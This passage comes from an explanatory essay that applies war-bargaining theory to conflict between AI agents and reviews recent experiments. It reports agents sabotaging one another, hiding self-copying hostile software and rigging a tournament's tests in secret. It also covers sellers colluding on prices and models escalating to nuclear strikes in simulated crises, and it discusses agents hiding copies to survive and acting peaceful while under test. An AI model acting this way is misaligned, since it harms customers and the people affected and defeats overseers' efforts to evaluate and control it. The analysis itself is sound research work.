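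According to Weisiger, this happens through a misunderstanding. One side attacks because it fears what a stronger rival will do later. The rival has no such plans, so it takes the attacker's explanation as an excuse for conquest and concludes that the attacker is aggressive by nature and will attack again after any settlement.

The Paraguayan War allows an unusually direct comparison because Paraguay attacked both Brazil and Argentina out of fear of decline. Weisiger finds that its fears were well founded about Argentina but not about Brazil. Argentina remained willing to negotiate, while Brazil insisted on removing Paraguay's ruler, Francisco Solano López. Paraguay probably lost more than half its population. In the Crimean War, by contrast, Russia understood why Britain was afraid and was willing to discuss terms throughout. Four wars are too few to establish a general rule, but Paraguay's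 conduct alone does not easily explain why Brazil and Argentina reacted so differently.

Two AI agents could make the same mistake. Suppose B attacks A because B wrongly believes A is secretly building a weapon. A knows there is no weapon, so it may decide that B simply wants to destroy it. If A could inspect B's reasoning, it might discover the error and offer proof that there is no weapon instead of fighting to the end. But an agent under attack has little time for an inspection, and good reason to suspect a trick in whatever its attacker shows it.

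An AI agent may be right to believe that its rival will keep attacking. Weisiger doubts that many human leaders are committed to endless war, since even very aggressive states have accepted compromises. That record is weaker evidence about AI agents, because their developers could accidentally give them goals that no compromise would satisfy.

Total wars are often fought to change the loser's government. The Allies replaced the Nazi government in 1945, but most Germans survived and could hope for a better life under a new one, so ordinary people and even soldiers had something to gain by surrendering. An AI agent that expected the victor to replace all its goals would have no reason to surrender while it had any chance of winning, so demanding that change could prolong the war.

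### Limits that both sides can recognise

Two sides may want a limited war and still fight a total one because each expects the other to go further. Goldstein describes this choice as a stag hunt, a game in which both players do best if they cooperate, but cooperating is risky because the other player might not. The table gives the payoffs from his example, with A's first.

| | B fights a limited war | B fights a total war |
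|---|---|---|
| A fights a limited war | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| A fights a total war | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

If A expects B to hold back, it gets 0.4 by holding back too and only 0.3 by waging total war. If A expects B to wage total war, its best choice is to do the same. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to hold back.

To limit a war, both sides need to expect the same limit, often without being able to discuss it. Schelling called an answer that stands out to everyone a focal point. When people can win a prize by all picking the same number without talking, they tend to pick 1. In war, coastlines, rivers and national borders can serve the same purpose. China and the United States fought each other in Korea without trying to conquer each other's territory. The distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons can also serve as a limit, because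 everyone can tell whether a bomb is nuclear, while countries could disagree endlessly about how large a bomb is acceptable.

Goldstein argues that many of these limits would be missing in a war between AIs and humans. AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory that humans could spare in return for the safety of their own. AIs might be immune to biological weapons and so gain nothing from a ban. Their computers might be in human cities. He suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, or publishing a "price list" that matches each city to a group of computers, so that each side knows what it would lose by attacking.

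Much of this argument depends on the two sides being different, but two AI agents might be very alike. Both would need chips, electricity, cooling and somewhere to store their weights, so each could answer an attack on its data centres with a similar attack. They might also share an interest in sparing the public power grid. If developers had trained both on much the same human writing, they would know the same borders and precedents. Two versions of one model might also predict each other's choices very well.

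But similarity would not give the agents a clear limit on how they fight. An army crossing a river is easy to see, but when an agent breaks into a rival's network, the rival may not be able to tell until too late whether it came to spy or to destroy. The agents would also have no past wars from which to learn which limits usually hold. Even a simple rule could be unfair. If A ran in three large data centres and B in thousands of small ones, a rule against attacking large data centres would protect only A.

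Two warring agents might limit the fighting by disabling each other's machines but leaving stored weights alone. Both would understand the rule, and destroying a rival's weights would more clearly be a step towards eliminating it than disabling a few servers. However, an agent cares about its stored weights only if it expects someone to run them again. If its sole aim is to make paperclips, a copy that stays in an archive forever does nothing to further that aim.

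The motive to eliminate a rival can also undermine a shared limit. Suppose the winner of a total war gains an extra 0.05 because its rival is gone, and each side has an even chance of winning when both fight without limits. Holding back is then worthwhile for A only if it is at least 71 per cent sure that B will hold back too. If the extra gain is more than 0.1, total war is better for A whatever B does, and no focal point can prevent it.

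### How a strong advantage for attackers could shorten wars

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that wars become worse as attacking becomes easier, but only up to a point, although people usually assume that the trend continues. They find that states are best off when defence has a strong advantage, and worst off when neither attack nor defence has one. A strong advantage for attackers falls in between, because wars are then likely but shorter and less damaging. The 2024 version keeps this conclusion but has not been peer reviewed.

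In their model, two identical states decide how much to spend on arms and then whether to attack. If the attacker's arms are x and the defender's are y, the attacker wins with probability

dx / (dx + y),

where d measures the advantage of attacking. When d is 1 and both sides have equal arms, each has an even chance, and 10 per cent more arms raises the attacker's chance by 2.4 percentage points. When d is 9, the attacker starts with a 90 per cent chance, and the extra arms add only 0.8 points. By far the best way to improve one's chances is then to be the attacker, so states have less reason to spend heavily on arms.

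Wars also become shorter as d rises. In a later version of the model, each military operation has a 1/(d + 1) probability of ending in a stalemate, and otherwise it decides the war. A war therefore takes two operations on average when d is 1, but only about 1.1 when d is 9.

Bressler and colleagues illustrate this with Napoleon's campaigns. They argue that the rich farmland and good roads of central Europe favoured attackers. Napoleon invaded Austria in 1805 with 210,000 men and won, taking Vienna in just over two months. Russia was poorer and much larger. Napoleon spent months assembling 685,000 men to invade it in 1812, and he lost most of them.

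Bressler and colleagues call such wars "less total" in the sense that states devote a smaller share of their resources to them. The loser is always eliminated in their model, so every war is still total in the sense of destroying an opponent. If the model applies to AI agents, a strong advantage for attackers would reduce the resources needed to eliminate a rival, which is a reason to expect more elimination. The winner also saves all the resources it would have spent on defence, so a sudden improvement in methods of attack could turn a peace that takes many resources to maintain into a short war of elimination.

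Weisiger doubts that defence spending explains many modern wars, because a war large enough to make that spending unnecessary would be extraordinarily costly. Bressler and colleagues similarly argue that nobody attacks, however great the advantage of attacking, if even a certain victory would bring more losses than gains. They suggest that nuclear weapons may have put many of today's states in this position. Two AI agents that could disable each other through software, leaving the machines intact, would lack that protection.

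Part of the result also depends on how impatient the states are. In the model, states that value the future as much as the present spend everything they have on arms in a war, even when attackers have a large advantage. An AI agent that planned for centuries would behave similarly, although its wars would still be shorter. The model also has only two states, which cannot merge or find allies.

### Hidden copies

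An AI agent can never be as sure that it has eliminated a rival as an army occupying a capital can be that the old government has gone, because one copy of the rival in an unknown data centre might be enough for it to return. If agent A has a 95 per cent chance of finding each copy of agent B, independently of the others, it has a 60 per cent chance of finding all of them when there are 10, and less than a 1 per cent chance when there are 100.

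A would do better if one discovery led to another. A list of backup sites, or a pattern in how B chose hiding places, could reveal most of the copies at once. To avoid this, B would want to let each copy choose its own location and tell no one. But copies that know nothing about each other can't coordinate a counterattack or agree on terms of surrender.

Hidden copies of B make an attack less attractive if A wants B gone so that A can stop spending on defence. Suppose complete safety would be worth 0.3 to A, but after an apparent victory A still needs two-thirds of its defences in case B returns. Victory then saves A only 0.1. States have a similar problem when they defeat an enemy's army and then face a costly insurgency. Reiter gives this as a reason why total victory is not always worth pursuing, citing Iraq and Afghanistan.

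The same uncertainty could lead an attacker to destroy much more. Suppose eliminating B is worth 0.3 to A. If A destroyed only the copies it knows about, it would lose 0.1 in the attack and have a 20 per cent chance of leaving none, for an average net loss of 0.04. If it destroyed every computer in the region that might hold a copy, it would lose 0.2 and have a 90 per cent chance of eliminating B, for an average net gain of 0.07. A would therefore choose the wider attack. If A needed those computers itself and their destruction raised its loss to 0.3, it would choose neither attack. The wider attack would also harm people who depended on those computers.

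Copies also make surrender harder to believe. B could hand over all its known machines while hiding a few copies to rebuild from later. A knows this, so it may keep fighting even after B has really given up. The closest comparison for states is a government in exile, though a single hidden copy could restore B more completely than such a government could restore a country.

However, a stored copy is harmless until someone runs it. If A could control or monitor all the computers powerful enough to run B, it would not need to find every copy. Permanently keeping B from running would still be total war, but it would be far less destructive than wrecking every machine where B might be stored.

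### Disarming a rival instead of destroying it

A could also fight a limited war to take B's weapons or restrict its computing power, leaving B running but too weak to threaten anyone. This might give A most of the safety that eliminating B would bring.

The formula that turns a ratio of computing power into a chance of victory shows how a limit on computing power could work. Suppose the side with twice the computing power wins 80 per cent of the time. If A limits B to a quarter of A's computing power, B's chance of winning a new war is about 6 per cent. If B's losses from fighting would equal a tenth of the prize's value, B would expect a net loss from war and would stay at peace even with a very small share of the prize.

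Better software could undermine the limit. If B learned to do twice as much with the same chips, its chance of victory would rise to 20 per cent, and after another doubling it would be A's equal. A would have to measure B's capabilities as well as count its chips, or keep reducing the number B has. B would probably regard repeated reductions as slow elimination and might fight before it became too weak.

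France faced a similar problem after the First World War. Germany's larger population and economy meant it would recover, so the French wanted to annex the Rhineland or make it independent. The region contained much of Germany's industry, and any German attack would have to come through it. France's allies opposed the plan, and France settled for a ban on German troops there. Hitler sent troops back in 1936. Weisiger thinks Germany would have found it much harder to threaten Europe again if the French plan had gone ahead.

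A limit on computing power could be easier to check than a ban on soldiers, because large data centres use a lot of electricity and give off heat, which makes them hard to hide. B could hide a file with its weights almost anywhere, so A can more easily verify that B has few computers than that B no longer exists. If A wants safety, this favours a limited war over trying to eliminate B, provided that A can keep watching for as long as B could recover.

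B also has more reason to accept such terms than to accept destruction. If it expects to keep 10 per cent of its machines, it may stop fighting as soon as its chances look poor. But A's promise to leave B that share is useful only if B believes it. Once disarmed, B cannot punish A for breaking the promise and may have to rely on others to do so.

### Other agents that could join the war

An agent that eliminates one rival may become a greater danger to the rest. Suppose A has 3 units of computing power, while B and C have 2 each. Under the same formula, if A fought B alone, A would have a 69 per cent chance of winning. If C joined B, A's chance would fall to 36 per cent. C has a reason to join, because if A beat B and captured half of B's machines, A would have twice C's computing power and an 80 per cent chance of beating C next.

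C might still prefer to wait. If the war destroyed all of B's machines and a third of A's, C would be as strong as A without having fought. So B can't count on C's help unless C expects A to win with few losses and keep what it captures. An attacker that destroys more than it captures may meet less resistance from others.

Coalitions are harder to form in a fast war. China had weeks to decide whether to enter the Korean War, but an AI agent might lose most of its machines within hours of the first attack. Its allies would need to have promised help beforehand and be able to recognise an attack at once. Goldstein imagines AI systems setting up mutual protection schemes, with a shared police force to defend members against humans and other AIs. He presents this as a step towards an AI government that could fight humans. Such a scheme might also deter AI agents from attacking one another.

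A reader of Goldstein's introduction, which was posted on an online forum, objected that it treats all AIs as one party. Goldstein replied that a group of AIs would only have to act together well enough to compete strategically with states. A defensive coalition of AI agents would need a similar ability to act together, and its members would have to trust each other not to use the war to strengthen their own positions.

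The prospect of a coalition should make an attacker limit its aims. C may tolerate A taking one of B's power stations, but it has much more to fear from A trying to remove B altogether. A would therefore want to show that its aims were limited, perhaps by stopping at an obvious boundary or letting C inspect the captured machines.

If A tried to eliminate B and failed, the coalition might decide that no settlement with A was safe. It could then demand unconditional surrender, as the Allies did in the Second World War. The threat of this response might deter A from attacking, but if A attacked anyway, the response would make the war more likely to end in A's destruction.

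Members of a winning coalition also have to deal with each other after the war. After Napoleon's final defeat in 1815, the victors left France as a great power, partly because they did not want any one of them to dominate Europe. AI agents that defeated a rival might likewise keep it running under tight limits, so that each could turn to it for help if another member of the coalition became too strong.

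## What experiments with present AI agents show

AI agents have not yet fought a war, but since 2025 researchers have put them into small conflicts, some on working computers and some in simulated worlds. The agents run on language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of human text, and they follow the researchers' written instructions. They attacked one another in some experiments and shared or made peace in others, and a small change in the instructions sometimes altered the result.

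### Three agents and one program

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a conflict that arose from ordinary programming work. Three copies of one Claude model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language (Go, Rust or TypeScript, according to TechRadar's *Why are 'paranoid' Claude agents launching a turf war*). The program was on a computer that all three could change, and at first none had any indication that the others existed. Anthropic carried out 120 four-hour runs per model. It based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use.

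All the models soon assumed that the other agents were getting in their way on purpose. They shut down rivals' programs, disabled rivals' accounts and disguised hostile software as another agent's work. Some of this software could copy itself.

The conflict could end by force, with one agent locking out the others, by passivity, with all but one giving up, or in a truce. It could also remain unsettled. With Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or remained unsettled.

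Truces became possible when the agents realised that their rivals had conflicting orders and were not simply hostile. In many of these runs, the agents left notes of apology, removed their hostile software and asked for a human to step in.

Agents that often make truces may also often strike first. In some runs with Mythos 5 and a related model, Mythos Preview, one agent locked out the others, then undid the lockout and made peace. One Mythos Preview agent reasoned that cutting off the others might harm real colleagues, but that an endless contest would leave the program unusable. This reasoning resembles Coe's argument that a fight can look better than a costly peace. Anthropic concluded that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can use force more quickly.

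In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a tournament to see which programming language performed best. The program could end up in only one language, so the tournament served the same purpose as a lottery for an indivisible prize. One agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win. In its private reasoning, it warned itself not to be seen picking tests that favored it. The losers let the Rust agent have the program and abandoned their own orders, although nothing forced them to. Agents that cared more about the prize might not have accepted the result.

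### Why the agents fought

Each agent disabled its rivals to finish a task. It presumably would have had no reason to do so if they had moved to another program, so it did not have an elimination motive in the sense used here. It also had no stake in its own survival. Losing its account meant failing the task, and its orders gave it no other reason to keep the account.

The agents inferred hostility from interference. When one agent restored its own version of the program, it undid another's work, which the other could take as evidence of an attack. This resembles reciprocal fear, except that the agents were reacting to damage already done rather than to an attack they expected.

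Seemant Sehgal, who runs a security company, told TechRadar that conflict is foreseeable when autonomous systems have competing objectives and the means to act. That explains why the fights began but not why they ended so differently, since every model had the same objectives and means.

Skill at working together may explain part of the difference. In another of Anthropic's experiments, up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game together. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed hundreds of changes to the code but completed few, often because the changes conflicted. They got in each other's way even when they shared a goal, so their record in the three-way conflict may reflect poor coordination as much as aggression. Anthropic attributes the poor coordination to the agents' failure to consider what the others wanted.

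Anthropic was testing its own products and chose which experiments to publish. It reported behaviour that reflects badly on those products, which makes its account more believable, but an outside team would need to repeat the runs before anyone could rely on the differences between models. All three agents in a run were copies of one model, and agents from different developers might find it harder to understand one another.

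### Crowding, collusion and misplaced trust

Agents can harm one another without attacking. Anthropic asked some agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automatic requests, repeated 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Each agent was only trying to get its own jobs accepted. Because the agents were so alike, they all chose the same tactic, and competing took far more effort than the jobs required.

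In a pricing game, three to eight agents sold goods they had all bought at the same wholesale price, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without a private channel still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list.

Self-interested agents can therefore make and keep a bargain without anyone enforcing it, in this case at their customers' expense. But the conditions made the bargain easier to keep, because if one seller undercut the others, they would see it on the list and could lower their own prices in the next round. If a first strike permanently disabled its victim, the victim could not retaliate.

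Being alike did not always help the agents cooperate. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents could talk to each other, but they all chose the same strategy and stopped cooperating at the same moment, which lowered everyone's score.

Agents that want to avoid a war also need to notice when a rival is lying. Anthropic tested this by giving an agent reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent had no warning that any source might be unreliable, but it could catch the liar by comparing reports that overlapped. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy at choosing routes fell to 62 per cent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 per cent.

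In another experiment, each agent in a group of four had some facts that the others lacked, and the facts they all knew favoured the wrong choice. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time and groups of other models only 17 to 36 per cent, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. An AI agent that consists of many copies could have the same weakness. If one copy learned that a rival was harmless, for example, it might fail to persuade the rest.

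### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had the language models GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Neither side saw the other's choice before making its own. The side that escalated further usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

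In 95 per cent of games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets. In 76 per cent, at least one side reached the level of threatening strikes on cities. The table shows how often each model reached these levels. A game between two copies of the same model counts as two appearances for that model.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
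|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of appearances | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved making concessions. The mildest action any model took, returning all forces to their starting positions, made up 6.9 per cent of choices. After one side threatened or launched a nuclear strike, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

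Deadlines made a large difference to GPT-5.2. It lost every game that had no deadline, and in those games it typically escalated no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, it won three-quarters of its games and typically went as far as threatening cities. This fits the theory that cooperation is harder to sustain when there is no later turn in which to punish an attack. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline.

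In the scenario closest to a preemptive war, Payne told each side that its rival was preparing a massive nuclear attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate. In one game, Gemini chose all-out war by the fourth turn, the only time any model did so deliberately. In another, Claude recognised that each side might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and de-escalated. Because Payne stated the first-strike advantage as a fact, the scenario tests how models act on that belief but not whether they would form it themselves.

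The evidence on preventive war has the same weakness. In every game about a rising and a declining power, Payne found arguments for acting before the balance shifted. But his instructions told the rising side that this was its moment to challenge the established order.

Believing what a rival said did not make peace more likely either. Two copies of Claude that rated each other as highly credible finished their game in seven turns, after a rapid nuclear escalation. In another scenario, two equally credible copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. Claude was mostly making threats, and credible threats have different effects from credible promises.

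### Objections to the nuclear games

In Payne's games, accidents could replace a nuclear-level move with one up to three steps higher. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post, objects that accidents could only escalate the conflict. The 21 games had 46 accidents, which produced two of the three all-out wars. Before the accidents changed its moves, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and several tactical strikes in the other. The post adds that the game rewarded aggression.

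The 95 per cent figure also makes the models' individual choices seem more extreme than they were. According to the post, even the most aggressive model chose the tactical nuclear level or higher in at most 11 per cent of its actions. An average game had about 31 choices across both sides. If each independently had a 10 per cent chance of reaching that level, 96 per cent of games would reach it at least once. Two of the options above that level are threats to attack cities, so not every move Payne counted as reaching it was a strike.

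Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games provide data about language models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. When AI agents are the subject, this objection matters less than their explanation of the results. They say the models learned from writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than backing down. Governments also overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. If Panda and Reddie are right, the models were partly imitating Cold War texts, and different training could produce different behaviour.

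In Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026), the arms-control researcher Tong Zhao suggests that AI models may not understand "stakes" as people do. A model loses nothing by losing one of these games, so its willingness to risk annihilation in them is weak evidence of how an agent with something to protect would act.

Payne accepts that 21 games are too few to be statistically confident about all the findings, and that newer models may behave differently. But the games show that a model can be cautious in one setting and very aggressive in another. A developer that tested GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have badly misjudged it.

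### Scarcity in simulated worlds

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents on a grid where every step used energy and agents died when they ran out. Agents could gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The researchers explained these rules to the agents but did not tell them to survive. When energy was abundant, agents reproduced and shared, though some GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents also attacked others.

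In a harsher test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and nothing to gather. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, and two Gemini 2.5 models attacked in half of theirs. The other five models never attacked. One of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials, even though this could shorten its life.

Two of the attackers gave reasons that fit a resource motive. One apologised to its neighbour, explained that it needed energy to survive, and attacked. The other attacked a neighbour that had already attacked it, but it also gave its low energy as the reason. Neither agent wrote that it wanted to remove a future threat.

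Masumori and Ikegami interpret the results as evidence of a survival instinct learned from human writing. The evidence is thin for such a strong claim. Every reported percentage is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests only six trials per model. When they added a sentence telling GPT-4o that it was a player in a simulation game, its attack rate fell from five in six to one in six. If the sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large would still arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials with or without the sentence.

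In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with five small language models as agents. Each agent used energy whenever it produced text, gained more by answering exam questions, and shut down when its energy reached zero unless another agent donated some. In the main competitive version, where each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy, no agent ever donated. In the cooperative version, where the goal was to maximise the group's total, one agent used 29 per cent of its actions to donate energy and ran out in two of the five runs.

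The researchers then let agents spend a small amount of energy to spoil a job so that no one could earn from it. Only one agent did this, four times, and only in the competitive version. This is weak evidence of restraint, because sabotage brought little benefit. There were normally 12 jobs a day for five agents, so a rival that lost one could usually take another. A test of whether agents would deny resources to a rival needs a resource that the rival can't easily replace.

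Agents can also do badly without violence. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes agents that harvest from a shared lake, some instructed to be selfish and others to be altruistic. In preliminary runs, most populations collapsed by about the fiftieth round. Where the lake was rich, altruistic agents sometimes took so little that they starved, and smaller models often lasted longer when they started out selfish.

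### What tests could reveal about first strikes

Researchers studying first strikes have to separate the possible motives for them. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) comes close to doing this with a game in which two countries compete for a resource and only one, Alpha, has nuclear weapons. If Alpha launches them, it destroys its rival, Beta, wins the game and faces no retaliation. But a launch both removes Beta and ends the competition for the resource, so either goal could motivate it. A launch would be much better evidence of a wish to eliminate Beta if Alpha could instead take the whole resource and leave Beta alive but harmless.

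Tests could also check whether agents respond to the conditions that matter in bargaining theory, such as whether the first-strike advantage is larger than both sides' combined losses from war. A researcher could keep the advantage fixed and run two versions of the same game, one with losses larger than the advantage and one with smaller losses. If agents attacked equally often in both, the theory would be a poor guide to their behaviour.

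How an agent understands the situation may matter as much as the payoffs. Several models refused to answer when researchers asked them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the question was presented as a move in an academic game. In the energy grid experiment, however, mentioning a game seemed to make GPT-4o attack less often. Neither result shows what an agent would do if it believed the strike was real.

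A far more capable agent might also recognise that it was being tested. If it intended to attack a rival one day, it would have good reason to behave peacefully until it had a real opportunity. Peaceful behaviour in a test would then be much weaker evidence than an attack, because an agent waiting to attack could behave just as peacefully as one with no such intention.

Even an agent that hides nothing might attack too rarely for a test to catch. If a model made no first strikes in 120 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 2.5 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, an agent with 50 separate opportunities would have about a 72 per cent chance of striking at least once. Showing that the rate was below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a strike, and the result would apply only to situations like those in the test.

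Present agents also differ from the agents in the theory in their goals and in how far ahead they plan. The programming agents worked for four hours on tasks set by other people. They had no property to defend, no successors to protect and no reason to worry about a rival's growth over the next decade. Preventive war depends on those concerns, so an experiment this short could miss the motive for it.

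The agents in Anthropic's experiment could also undo a first strike by letting locked-out rivals back in, and those rivals were still there to negotiate with. In a further experiment, Anthropic could make lockouts permanent and tell the agents so. That might make truces rarer, because the first successful strike would end the contest, or it might make strikes rarer, because agents would hesitate to do something they could not reverse.
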